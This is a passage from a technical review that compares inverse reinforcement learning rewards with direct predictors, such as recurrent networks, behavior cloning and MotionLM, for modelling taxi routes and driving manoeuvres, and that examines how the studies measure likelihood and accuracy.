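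On the taxi trips, the average log probability of a route was −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under the action-based model. This gap of 1.06 nats makes the average route 2.9 times as probable under the maximum entropy model. The models differed much less in how often their most probable route matched the driver's. The two routes matched for at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips with the maximum entropy model and 50.4% with the action-based model.

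Two details make the likelihood result less certain. The paper reports these as scores on the training trips in its text but on withheld trips in the caption of its results table. This probably matters little, because with only 22 features per model and about 1,850 training trips, the approximation in the previous section implies that scores on training and new trips should differ by only about 0.01 nats. The second detail could matter more. To save time, the researchers fitted the maximum entropy model over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all possible paths. If they also computed the reported probabilities within that class, the model spread its probability over fewer paths, which would raise its score even if it described the drivers no better.

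A probability of one third for each route may not be right anyway. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are identical except for the last block. Many drivers would see them as one route with a small variation, so 50% for route 3 would be closer to the truth. Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, trace the problem to the assumption in logit-type route models that the unobserved part of each route's appeal is independent of every other route's, which is implausible when routes share roads. Maximum entropy IRL on road maps belongs to this family of models.

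The assumption also affects forecasts. If the last block of route 1 closes, the maximum entropy model divides route 1's drivers evenly between routes 2 and 3, although nearly all of them would presumably switch to route 2. The action-based model sends all of them to route 2. Econometricians have developed extensions to handle overlapping routes. Tran and colleagues describe one, the nested recursive logit, which lets the amount of randomness vary across the road network.

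Later results don't consistently favor either way of normalizing. The Google Maps study fitted a maximum entropy model and an action-based model with the same linear reward, and the action-based model did better, with an NLL of 3.93 against 4.44 for car trips and 3.63 against 3.96 for two-wheelers. With the study's most flexible reward, the maximum entropy model was slightly ahead for cars but still behind for two-wheelers. The advantage that Ziebart and colleagues found in Pittsburgh therefore doesn't hold generally, and a reward-based model may do worse than a direct model partly because of how its planner assigns probabilities.

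### Recurrent networks in Porto and Shanghai

In *Modeling Trajectories with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wu and colleagues tested direct models that can share information between roads. Their data come from 442 taxis in Porto in 2013 and 2014 and from 13,650 taxis in Shanghai over ten days in April 2015. They kept only trips with passengers and prepared a small and a large map of each city. The smallest of the four maps has 6,117 road segments and 486,268 trips, and the largest has 60,200 segments and 3.7 million trips. On each map they used 80% of the trips for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

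Their restricted recurrent network gives unconnected roads a probability of zero by means of a mask M, which is 1 if road j connects to the current road i and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes a score z for every road in the city, and a masked softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next road is j) = Mᵢⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ Mᵢₖ exp(zₖ)

Without the mask, the network must learn the map from the trips. The paper proves that this takes more hidden units as the number of roads grows, unless the network's weights grow instead. On Shanghai trips, cutting an unmasked network from 400 hidden units to 50 raised its NLL from 5.27 to 19.90.

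The researchers tried a second design, which compresses the trip so far into 200 numbers and passes them to a small classifier specific to the current road. Each classifier's only options are the exits from its road, so this design also rules out impossible moves.

Both designs represent each road and each destination as an *embedding*, a list of 400 to 600 numbers that the network adjusts during training. Embeddings help with the sparse data that made the Pittsburgh tables predict poorly. When the researchers plotted some of the learned destination embeddings, streets close together on the map mostly had similar ones. A trip to one address can therefore improve predictions for the house around the corner, which can't happen in a table that keeps separate counts for each destination. Giving the network the destination's coordinates instead worked much worse.

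For comparison, Wu and colleagues built Markov tables that match the last one, two or three roads, with a separate set of counts for each destination. They also fitted maximum entropy IRL and a Bayesian IRL model from earlier research on taxi routes. The Bayesian model was too slow for the large maps. With destinations known, the NLL per trip and the accuracy per step were:

| Model | Small Porto | Large Porto | Small Shanghai | Large Shanghai |
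|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov table, last road | 6.20 (94.2%) | 8.91 (92.3%) | 7.40 (88.5%) | 7.38 (89.1%) |
| Markov table, last three roads | 6.21 (93.6%) | 8.93 (91.7%) | 7.31 (87.0%) | 7.24 (88.0%) |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 7.84 (93.7%) | 8.87 (93.2%) | 7.28 (91.2%) | 6.59 (92.0%) |
| Bayesian IRL | 5.84 (95.5%) | – | 6.67 (91.4%) | – |
| Recurrent network, no mask | 3.74 (97.1%) | 5.63 (96.7%) | 5.27 (93.6%) | 5.67 (94.4%) |
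| Recurrent network, mask | 3.21 (97.2%) | 3.96 (96.9%) | 4.21 (94.1%) | 3.97 (94.9%) |
| Recurrent network, separate classifiers | 3.12 (97.2%) | 3.98 (97.0%) | 4.22 (94.2%) | 3.96 (94.9%) |

On small Porto, the best network leads maximum entropy IRL by 4.72 nats, so it assigns the average trip about 110 times the probability. On large Shanghai, it leads by 2.63 nats, a factor of 14. The differences in accuracy look minor by comparison, at 3.5 percentage points on small Porto and 2.9 on large Shanghai.

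The two measures agree more closely than they seem to, because accuracy is averaged over steps, many of which are probably easy. On a trip of 40 steps, 3.5 points of accuracy would mean 1.4 fewer mistakes, and a single turn that a model gave a 2% probability adds 3.9 nats to the log loss. The network's error rate on small Porto is 2.8%, less than half of the 6.3% for maximum entropy IRL.

Still, accuracy alone would give a different ranking in some cases. On small Shanghai, maximum entropy IRL chose the right road 2.7 percentage points more often than the one-road table, but its NLL was only 0.12 nats better. It must have given the driver's choice less probability than the table did, either when its prediction was right or when it was wrong. The published averages don't show which.

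### Why the ranking reversed

On three of the four maps in the 2017 study, the reward-based model, maximum entropy IRL, had a lower NLL than any of the Markov tables, although its lead was less than 0.05 nats on two of them. It clearly lost to the tables only on small Porto. Most of the reversal comes from the recurrent networks, since the Pittsburgh study tested nothing comparable.

The Porto tables had far more data per road segment than the Pittsburgh tables. Pittsburgh had about 9,000 usable trips on over 300,000 segments, or one trip for every 32 segments. Large Porto had 21 trips per segment and small Porto about 80. Counting turns separately for each destination made the Pittsburgh tables worse, but on small Porto it cut the one-road table's NLL from 8.32 to 6.20. More data can't be the whole explanation, though, because small Shanghai had even more trips per segment than small Porto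 and its tables did no better than maximum entropy IRL.

The reward had changed as well. Wu and colleagues blame the poor result of maximum entropy IRL on its having only 20 parameters. They cite *Navigate Like a Cabbie* as the source of this baseline, but the Pittsburgh turn predictor had a separate weight for each of thousands of roads, which is impossible with 20 parameters. The baseline is closer to the 22-feature model in the other 2008 paper. If taxi drivers in Porto avoid one avenue, the 20-parameter reward can represent this only by making every avenue of that kind less attractive.

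The Pittsburgh turn results don't include a model without separate road weights, so it is hard to tell how much those weights helped. The two 2008 papers allow a rough comparison. Their fastest-route baselines matched almost the same share of trips, 43.1% and 44.0%, which suggests that the two tests were about equally hard. The 22-feature model matched 53.0% and the richer model 61.0%. But the richer model also had time and traffic features and trained on four times the share of trips, so its separate road weights may account for only part of the eight-point difference.

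The 2017 experiments isolate the effect of the mask. With destinations known, it improved predictions by between 0.5 and 1.7 nats per trip. The mask can't explain the networks' lead over maximum entropy IRL, because even the unmasked network beat that method on every map.

Among the direct models, knowing the destination lowered the masked network's NLL by about 4 nats on every map, but the one-road table's by only 0.6 to 2.1. On large Porto, where data were sparsest, the network's reduction was more than six times the table's. One would expect this if the network applies what it learns about one destination to others nearby.

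The experiments don't separate the effects of memory, flexible parameters and the planner. Unlike maximum entropy IRL, the network can use the whole trip so far, has hundreds of parameters for each road and destination, and doesn't assume that drivers plan. Any of these differences could account for much of its lead, and no model in the 2017 comparison has the network's embeddings without its memory.

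The Markov tables suggest how much memory might help. When the destination was unknown, matching three roads instead of one lowered their NLL by 0.6 to 0.8 nats, but part of that gain probably arose because the earlier roads helped indicate where the taxi was going. When the destination was known, the longer history lowered NLL by at most 0.14 nats and sometimes raised it slightly, though this may only reflect sparse counts. A recurrent network could benefit more from the history, for example if the early part of a trip shows that the driver likes highways. None of the models had the driver's identity, so the trip so far was the only available evidence of such preferences.

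Bayesian IRL predicts from an inferred reward and has no memory of earlier roads, yet on small Porto it scored 2.00 nats better than maximum entropy IRL. That closed 42% of the 4.72-nat gap between maximum entropy IRL and the best network. On small Shanghai it closed 20% of the gap. The two IRL models differ both in their rewards and in how they turn rewards into probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. But it does show that a good part of the gap came from this version of maximum entropy IRL and not from reward-based prediction in general.

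The test also favored models that can learn each destination separately. On small Porto, an average of 64 training trips ended on each road, so most test trips probably went to destinations the networks had seen in training. A reward that applies to every destination is most useful for destinations missing from the training data, but these experiments did not test those separately.

Two more models would have separated most of these causes. A network with the same embeddings but no memory would have shown what the earlier part of the trip contributes. Maximum entropy IRL with a richer reward would have shown how much of the gap was due to having only 20 parameters. Researchers have since run versions of the second test with neural-network rewards.

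## Road routes predicted with neural-network rewards

Replacing a simple reward with a neural network can make a reward-based model much better at predicting routes. On taxi trips in Shanghai, such a model gave held-out trips a higher probability than a cloned policy did. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) gave both models the same inputs and the same kind of policy network, so its comparison is fairer than the earlier ones in Pittsburgh and Porto. However, the reward-based model's predictions almost certainly came from a policy network that the reward had helped to train, rather than from planning with the reward.

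The trips come from 10,609 taxis over six days in April 2015, in a part of the city with 712 road links. Zhao and Liang kept only trips with passengers. They also dropped trips with fewer than 15 links, because about 80% of those followed the shortest path. This left 24,470 trips, which they split at random into five equal parts. They tested on each part in turn, taking 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training trips from the other four.

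### Training a policy against a classifier

Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together. The policy network takes in features of the current road and of the roads it leads to, and outputs a probability for each turn. The classifier, a second network, estimates the probability D that a move came from a real driver and not from the policy. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy generates trips between random pairs of places.
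2. An update to the classifier makes it better at separating the drivers' moves from the generated ones.
3. Each generated move receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which is high if the move resembles a real driver's.
4. An update to the policy, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than expected.

As described earlier, D = exp f/(exp f + π), where f is the classifier's score for the move and π is the probability that the policy gives it. The reward in step 3 therefore equals f − log π. The −log π term is the bonus for spreading choices that leads to the soft Bellman equations. Step 4 thus plans for f gradually and approximately, without solving those equations for the whole map. Solving them would take a lot of computation here because the reward changes with the destination.

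Zhao and Liang found that when the reward in adversarial IRL ignored the destination, as it does in maximum entropy IRL, the generated trips took very long to arrive or circled forever. They therefore made both the reward and the policy depend on the destination.

The behavior-cloning model has the same policy network, but its training directly raises the probability of the recorded moves. A third model, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains this network against a classifier, but isn't designed to recover a reward. The comparison also includes an older reward-based model, recursive logit, which is the econometricians' version of maximum entropy IRL on a road network. Its reward is linear in road length, road type and turn direction.

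### Why cloning lost on log probability

The adversarial model did best on all four of the study's measures, including the average log probability of held-out trips. All three neural models beat recursive logit and two models that choose among the five shortest paths. The other three measures compare generated routes with real ones. One of them, edit distance, is the number of links one would have to add, remove or replace to turn a generated route into a real one, divided by the real route's length. With 10,000 training trips, the adversarial model's edit distance was 0.228. GAIL's generated routes were about equally good from one run to the next, but its log probabilities varied widely.

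It is surprising that cloning scores lower than the adversarial model on log probability, because cloning directly maximizes the log probability of the training trips. No parameters of the shared policy network can give those trips a higher probability than the best possible clone does. The adversarial model's higher score on new trips must therefore come from better generalization, unless the cloning runs ended before reaching the best fit.

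Zhao and Liang's explanation is that cloning treats moves as independent and considers only the immediate return, whereas adversarial IRL accounts for the rest of the trip. This is a good reason to expect cloned trips to drift off course and score worse on the measures based on generated routes, but it doesn't explain the log probabilities. A trip's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its moves, so fitting the moves separately loses nothing. Like the cloned policy, the adversarial policy also has no memory of earlier roads.

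A likelier explanation is that the clone overfitted. A hundred trips contain perhaps 2,000 moves, which is very little for a neural network, and the clone's results were unstable when the training set was small. Adversarial training generates 8,192 further samples in every round, for 1,000 rounds or more. These samples contain no new information about drivers, but they train the policy on roads that none of the recorded trips used, with a reward that the classifier extrapolates from the roads in those trips. If overfitting is the cause, a simpler remedy, such as stopping the cloning early, might close part of the gap. It would also be faster, since with 100 trips the clone took about two minutes to train and the adversarial model took an hour and 40 minutes.

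The two models performed more similarly when Zhao and Liang used them to forecast the traffic on each road. The adversarial model was the most accurate, and behavior cloning was second by a small margin.

### What the result means for the reward

Zhao and Liang define the log-probability score without saying where the probabilities come from. For the traffic forecasts, they take the turn probabilities from the policy network, and no step of their method plans with the finished reward. The running times also suggest that the policy network makes all the predictions. Generating the test routes took 1.5 seconds with the adversarial model and 1.6 seconds with the clone, as expected if both simply evaluate the same network.

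The result is therefore evidence that a learned reward is a useful training signal, but not of how well the reward would predict routes if it were taken out of the classifier and used to solve the soft Bellman equations. Those predictions could well be worse. Late in training, the classifier sees few examples of mistakes the policy has stopped making, so its scores for those moves may no longer be accurate. A planner that starts from scratch could exploit these errors.

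Drivers' preferences are also hard to infer from this reward. The classifier's score has two parts, f = g + γh(s′) − h(s). Zhao and Liang treat g as the reward and h as a shaping term that accounts for what comes later in the trip. This separation is reliable only under the conditions listed earlier, including that the reward depends only on the state. Their g also depends on the turn and the destination, so training can move any amount of shaping from h to g without changing f.

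They measured how much each input contributes to the reward. Main roads raise it and turns lower it. Left turns lower it more than right turns, which makes sense in a city where people drive on the right. The distance to the destination contributes far more than any other input, but part of this may be reward shaping. A bonus for every kilometer of progress adds nearly the same total to every route between two points, so it hardly affects which route is best.

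This distance comes from a planner. Before training, Zhao and Liang ran a shortest-path algorithm and gave the networks the remaining distance to the destination, along with the number of links and turns and the types of road on the shortest path. When they removed these inputs, the adversarial model's edit distance rose from 0.228 to 0.829 and its trips easily got stuck in loops. The clone has the same inputs, so its predictions also depend on planning. Much of both models' apparent pursuit of a destination comes from this shortest-path calculation, which involved no learning.

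Zhao and Liang also estimated how much pooling all drivers worsens predictions. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, they added a learned description of each driver to the adversarial model's inputs. The average log probability of a held-out trip rose from −4.21 to −3.87, which makes the trip 1.4 times as probable.

### Destinations missing from the training data

Zhao and Liang also ran a harder test than the random split, in which the training and test trips had no destinations in common. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, cloning did much worse than the other models, including recursive logit. With 10,000, it did about as well as the adversarial model. The adversarial model outperformed the traditional models with only 100 trips and improved only slightly beyond 1,000.

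As in Pittsburgh, planning for a shared reward helped when data were scarce. The clone has to learn from examples how drivers weigh distance, turns and road types, and 1,000 trips were evidently too few. Extra data made little difference to recursive logit, which has few weights to estimate.

By 10,000 trips, however, the clone had learned a rule that also worked for new destinations, because its inputs describe a destination by how far away it is and what lies on the way there. The recurrent networks in the 2017 study learned a separate embedding for each destination, so they would have had little information about one that was missing from the training data. Whether a direct model can handle new destinations therefore depends heavily on how the researcher describes them.

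This is still a mild test of generalization. The trips end on 664 of the 712 links, so most held-out destinations probably have close neighbors in the training data. Tran and colleagues caution that success with new destinations doesn't prove the reward would stay the same in another city or under a different transport policy.

### Richer rewards in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives the clearest evidence on how much a richer reward helps, because it fits several rewards with the same planners. The full road network has 200 million states, and 110 million routes were used for training. To keep the computation manageable, the paper compares methods on nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando.

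The paper tests four rewards. The linear reward is a weighted sum of features such as predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface. The neural reward passes these features through a small neural network. The sparse reward has a separate weight for every connection in the road network, 360 million worldwide, with a penalty that pushes most of them toward zero. The fourth reward is the sum of the neural and sparse rewards.

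With maximum entropy planning, replacing the linear reward with the combined one lowered the NLL of car trips from 4.44 to 2.89, which makes the average trip 4.7 times as probable. In the 2017 experiments in Porto and Shanghai, recurrent networks outperformed maximum entropy IRL by 2.6 to 4.9 nats per trip. The cities and maps differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but a gain of 1.55 nats from the reward alone suggests that the 20-parameter reward in those experiments caused a substantial part of the gap.

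The Google researchers also introduced a new planner, receding-horizon inverse planning. It uses the soft maximum for the next H moves and then assumes that the driver follows the single best route to the destination. If H is 1, this is the action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues tested in Pittsburgh, and if H is unlimited, it is the maximum entropy model. With H = 10, two good routes that separate three moves ahead make their shared road more attractive than one good route would, but two routes that separate fifty moves ahead count only once.

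A horizon of 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is weak. With the combined reward, the new planner matched only about 0.2 percentage points more routes than the next-best one, both for cars (p = 0.051) and for two-wheelers such as mopeds (p = 0.122). The choice of reward made a much larger difference, as the results for the new planner show:

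| Model | Cars: NLL | Cars: exact matches | Two-wheelers: NLL | Two-wheelers: exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | – | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | – | 44.8% |
| Linear reward | 3.93 | 45.5% | 3.63 | 49.4% |
| Neural reward | 3.59 | 46.3% | 3.30 | 50.0% |
| Sparse reward | 26.75 | 49.3% | 8.87 | 54.1% |
| Neural plus sparse reward | 2.88 | 50.3% | 2.66 | 55.6% |

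An exact match means that the route with the highest reward was the same as the driver's route from start to finish.

### The right route with a terrible likelihood

For cars, predictions made with the sparse reward matched the driver's exact route more often than those made with the neural reward (49.3% versus 46.3%). But the sparse reward's negative log-likelihood was 23 nats worse, meaning that it assigned the average trip a probability about ten billion times lower.

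Both results can be true because only the NLL depends on how much higher the best route's reward is than the others'. Suppose 60% of drivers take route A and 40% take route B. If A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's, the model gives A a probability of 0.60, for an average NLL of 0.67. If we multiply every reward by 100, A's reward is 40 higher. The model still picks A and is right 60% of the time, but it gives B a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰, so each driver on B adds 40 nats and the average NLL is 16.

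The sparse reward may have a similar problem of scale. All the rewards start from the hand-tuned travel costs. Fitting the linear or neural reward can shrink those costs across the whole map, but the sparse reward only adds a separate correction to each connection. Another possible explanation is that a few connections have enormous penalties, which would produce a very high NLL whenever a driver used one. The choice of planner makes little difference, as the sparse reward's NLL for cars is between 26.7 and 26.9 with all three planners that give probabilities. Adding the neural reward solves the problem, and the combined reward is the best of the four on both measures.

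The sparse reward predicts drivers' routes better than the neural reward does, but someone who saw only the NLLs would conclude that it had missed something important about what drivers want. Researchers can guard against this mistake by multiplying the whole reward by one number, chosen on separate data to give the best likelihood, and scoring the model again. If most of the gap in NLL disappears, the reward ranked the routes well and the model was wrong mainly about how consistently people choose.

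### What the accuracy gains measure

The paper's main results are relative gains in route accuracy of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers over the hand-tuned penalties. Worldwide, the share of car routes that the model matched exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. For two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in the nine metropolitan areas, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The gains show that fitting a reward to trips beats setting one by hand, but they aren't evidence about direct behavior models, which the researchers didn't test.

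Better predictions also don't guarantee that the reward describes preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the sparse reward gave it a large bonus. The bonus corrects an error in the map rather than reflecting a preference for gated roads. Researchers can't check each of the 360 million weights for an explanation like this.

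Another reason for caution is that the trips come from people who were using Google's navigation at the time. Tran and colleagues point out that because a platform influences the routes its users take, those routes may not reflect the preferences of the wider population. If drivers mostly follow the directions they are given, a reward fitted to their trips will partly reproduce the way Google's earlier routing system scored routes.

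### Why Google tested no cloned policy

The Google researchers ruled out cloning because learning and running a policy for every destination would take too many resources. For S states and A actions, they count SA entries in a table of rewards and S²A in a table of turn probabilities. The S²A formula gave 270 billion entries for Pittsburgh. With 360 million connections and 200 million possible destinations, the table of turn probabilities would have 72 quadrillion entries.

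This count applies only to tables. Zhao and Liang's cloned network doesn't grow with the number of destinations, because a few features represent the destination. Such a network could have served as a baseline in the nine metropolitan areas, although it would have required computing the shortest-path features for every trip.

The researchers' other argument applies to any learned policy. A navigation service can compute each connection's reward once, store it, and find the best route for any request with a fast search algorithm, whereas a policy network would have to run again at every step of every requested route. They also cite a theoretical result that cloning's errors can grow with the square of a trip's length, a serious concern when the average car trip has about 100 segments. These are good reasons for a navigation company to prefer a reward. They don't establish which kind of model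 would give held-out trips the higher probability, since a model too slow for a phone app could still predict drivers better.

### Comparisons that leave the destination open

The direct models that Zhao and Liang tested had no memory of earlier roads, and the Google study tested no direct models. Neither study therefore shows whether a model with a neural reward could match the recurrent networks that did best in Porto and Shanghai. Nor does either study show whether it could match a newer sequence model such as RoutesFormer, which *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* describes as a strong baseline for route choice.

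*TrajGAIL* compares a recurrent network with two versions of maximum entropy IRL, but both versions use a linear reward, and the comparison does not use likelihoods. The researchers used simulated traffic and 59,553 taxi trips through the Gangnam district of Seoul. The models had to generate whole trips, including where they ended. The comparison also includes a Markov table and the paper's own model, a form of GAIL with a recurrent network as its memory.

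The main measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts how many short stretches of a generated route also occur in real ones. When all simulated trips had the same start and destination, nearly every model scored above 0.99. With many starts and destinations, the Markov table and both IRL models scored lower, while the two models with memory stayed close to perfect. On the Seoul trips, the model with adversarial training scored 0.997 and the plain recurrent network 0.973. The researchers attribute the plain network's lower score to its occasionally generating routes that no taxi in the data had taken.

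They credit memory for the success of the two best models. The Markov table's results support this, because with this much data on a small network, a table should capture most of what can be predicted from the current road alone. But, as in Porto and Shanghai, memory may have helped partly by indicating where the taxi was heading, which Zhao and Liang's models were already given.

BLEU can't replace likelihood here, because a model that generated the same common route every time would get a perfect score while giving most real trips a probability near zero. Adversarial training carries this risk. *TrajGAIL* reports that its model produced only a few specific routes unless each training round generated enough sample trips.

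A reward-based model can also be less accurate than a plain Markov table. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used license-plate records from 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil, to predict which sensor a car would pass next. Their reward has two weights, one for distance and one for travel time. Because the destination is unknown, the model estimates the probability of each destination from the trip so far and averages its predictions over all of them. It was right 69.6% of the time, against 74.1% for a table that used only the car's current location.

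This is the reverse of the result in Pittsburgh, where the reward-based model easily beat the tables. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The Fortaleza table had about 144 training trips for every sensor, while Pittsburgh had far fewer trips than road segments. The Pittsburgh reward was also far richer, and its model knew the destination. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues treat the table as an upper bound on accuracy, but a model with memory can exceed it, and they mention an earlier recurrent network that did slightly better than a Markov model at the same task. They report only accuracy, and the models could rank differently by likelihood, as the Google results show.

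## Recorded driving: inferred rewards against learned motion predictors

Between junctions, drivers also choose how fast to go, when to brake and when to change lanes. Studies of this finer motion rarely report a likelihood gap between reward-based models and direct predictors, as the route studies do. The two kinds of model usually assign probabilities to different things, and the main benchmarks mostly score forecasts by their distance from the recorded path.

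### Summing over every possible trajectory

To give a trajectory a probability, maximum entropy IRL needs the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. On a road map, the soft Bellman equations compute this sum exactly. But speed and steering can take any value in a continuous range, so modeling them turns the sum into an integral. *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) models seven-second lane changes in which the driver sets a speed and a steering rate every tenth of a second. The integral then runs over about 140 numbers, and trying ten values of each would mean evaluating about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations.

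They use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the reward near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic. If g is the slope of the total reward with respect to the driver's d control inputs, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the log density of the recorded inputs is

log p ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Near a peak of the reward, the first term is zero if no small change in the driving would have increased the reward, and negative otherwise. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. Fitting therefore favors rewards under which the recorded driving was close to a sharp peak. For example, if the reward for a single input u is −2u² and the driver chose u = 0.5, then g = −2, H = −4, and the log density is −0.50 + 0.69 − 0.92 = −0.73. This value is exact because a quadratic reward gives a normal distribution.

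The distribution over real driving trajectories often has several peaks. If changing lanes now and waiting for the next gap are equally good, the approximation covers only the option the driver took. It then overstates the density by a factor of two, which adds 0.69 nats to the log-likelihood.

Samavi and colleagues fitted their rewards with this likelihood but tested them by distance. For each of 163 held-out lane changes on American and German highways, they planned the trajectory with the highest reward and measured how far it was from the driver's. Adding two features for staying away from erratic cars reduced the average error on all seven parts of the test data, by 1% to 14%. A car counted as erratic if a learned motion predictor had just forecast its position badly, so a direct model supplied part of the reward. They did not compare their rewards with a direct model of the lane change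 itself.

### Choosing among thirty maneuvers

A short list of candidate paths can also replace the integral. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) assumes that a driver imagines a few maneuvers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward). Each of the at most 33 candidates is a smooth five-second path that ends in the current lane or a neighboring one, at one of 11 speeds. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, comfort, the distance to other cars and how hard the maneuver would make other drivers brake.

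The researchers used recordings of 100 vehicles on US Highway 101, half of which changed lanes. They cut each vehicle's drive into 50 five-second pieces, fitted a separate reward for each driver to 35 of them and tested it on the other 15. They also fitted one shared reward to 150 pieces from 20 vehicles. The error is the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable predicted positions.

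| Model | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 m |
| Shared reward | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The reward-based models' lead over the two simple baselines is hard to interpret. Each baseline made one forecast, while the reward-based models were scored on the best of three. In the simulation that scored the candidates, surrounding cars followed their recorded future paths, which no real forecaster would know, unless the maneuver forced them to brake. When Huang and colleagues replaced those paths with forecasts, the personal reward's error rose to 2.32 m.

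The personal reward's lead over the shared one is doubtful too. Each car spent only 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch, so its fifty pieces of five seconds each must overlap, with a new one starting about every second. A random split then puts nearly the same driving in the training and test data, which most helps a reward fitted to that one driver. The study also has no neural predictor, so it can't show how an inferred reward compares with a strong direct model.

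Huang and colleagues report log-likelihoods only for the training data. With the personal rewards, the log-likelihood averages −2.06 per piece, compared with −3.40 if 30 candidates had equal rewards, so the fitted rewards make the recorded maneuver nearly four times as probable as a uniform guess would. But the log-likelihood also depends on the number of candidates. Spacing the target speeds half a meter per second apart instead of one would nearly double that number and lower the log-likelihood by about 0.65 nats with the same reward.

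In one of their experiments, a worse list of candidate trajectories raised the likelihood. When the simulated cars no longer braked for the driver, the training log-likelihood of the personal rewards improved from −2.06 to −2.02, but the test error grew from 2.07 m to 2.15 m. With the shared reward, the test error grew from 2.68 m to 3.17 m. The researchers attribute this to many lane changes ending in simulated crashes, though in real traffic the other drivers would have made room. These candidates added almost nothing to the normalizing sum, which left more probability for the recorded maneuver.

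A probability over candidates can't be compared directly with a density over positions. In this study, candidates with neighboring target speeds end 2.5 meters apart along the road, so a probability of 0.13 for one of them covers an area of road, whereas a neural predictor might report a density of 0.05 per square meter at the driver's exact position. Converting one into the other requires choosing the size of each candidate's area. A fair comparison would divide the road into the same cells for both models and score the probability each model assigns to the cells the driver passed through.

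### Driving as a sequence of tokens

Most direct predictors encode the map and every road user's recent motion with a neural network, then output several possible paths with a probability for each. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), built at Waymo, uses the training method of language models. It converts motion into tokens, each recording how a road user's movement over half a second differed from its movement over the previous half second. Each token combines one of 13 lengthwise values with one of 13 sideways values, so there are 169 possible tokens, and eight seconds of driving take 16 tokens.

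MotionLM's transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the scene and the past tokens of all the road users it models together. It treats their choices within the same half second as independent, since drivers generally need at least that long to react to a braking car. Training maximizes the log probability of the recorded tokens given the true history, so MotionLM is a form of behavior cloning with memory.

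Its likelihood is well defined, but it too depends on the units. A uniform guess has a loss of 5.13 nats per token, and doubling the number of values in each direction would add 1.39 nats. A reward-based planner that used the same tokens as its actions would have a directly comparable score.

MotionLM produced its forecasts by sampling up to 512 futures from each of up to eight trained copies of the model and grouping them into six. In 2023 it ranked first on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset's leaderboard for pairs of interacting road users, which ranks models by mean average precision. MotionLM scored 0.218, and the previous leader, JFP, scored 0.205. JFP's forecasts were slightly closer to the recorded paths on average, at 0.88 m against 0.89 m. The published rivals in both of the paper's leaderboard comparisons were also direct predictors, so we can't tell from these results how a reward-based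 model would have ranked.

Seff and colleagues also found that a predictor can score better for the wrong reason. They gave MotionLM the true path of one road user and had it forecast the other's. The precision score rose by 3.7% when the model received the path only as time passed, and by 8.2% when it had the whole path from the start. The researchers largely attributed the extra gain to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. For example, if a car waiting behind another moves off, the car in front has almost certainly moved already. A self-driving car that used this correlation for planning could predict that starting forward would make the car in front move.

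### What the benchmarks measure

Argoverse, another public driving dataset, scores six forecasts per case. The Waymo leaderboards use some of the same measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| minADE | Average distance between the recorded path and the closest forecast |
| minFDE | Distance between the recorded endpoint and the closest forecast's endpoint |
| Miss rate | On Argoverse, the share of cases in which no forecast ends within 2 m of the driver |
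| Brier score | (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave its closest forecast |
| brier-minFDE | The sum of minFDE and the Brier score |
| Mean average precision | How well the model's confidence separates matching forecasts from the rest |

None of these is a likelihood. The first three ignore the forecasts' probabilities, so a model could give its best forecast a probability of 0.001 without getting a worse score. The Brier score uses the probability the model gave its own closest forecast, not the probability it gave what the driver did, so two models may be scored on different events. It also barely penalizes extreme overconfidence. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% adds only 0.02 to the Brier score but 4.6 nats to an NLL.

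### Rewards inside neural predictors

Several researchers have combined the two approaches. *Regularizing Neural Networks for Future Trajectory Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Choi, Min and Choi, 2019) uses a reward only during training. Its predictor is a recurrent network with an encoder that processes the past path and a decoder that forecasts the future path without any planning. During training, the encoder also predicts each step of the past path. A reward function learns to score the real positions above the predicted ones, and the encoder learns to close that gap.

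On drone videos of pedestrians and vehicles on a campus, adding the reward lowered the average error from 28.0 to 23.1 pixels, compared with 25.7 for CarNet, a competing model. The paper also reports an error of 21.5 pixels, but for that result the researchers chose the strength of the reward term separately for each set of test videos, using the test results. On pedestrian videos the reward helped much less, and a regularizer without a reward did about as well. The results show that a reward can help a network learn useful features, but they do not show that the reward itself predicts well.

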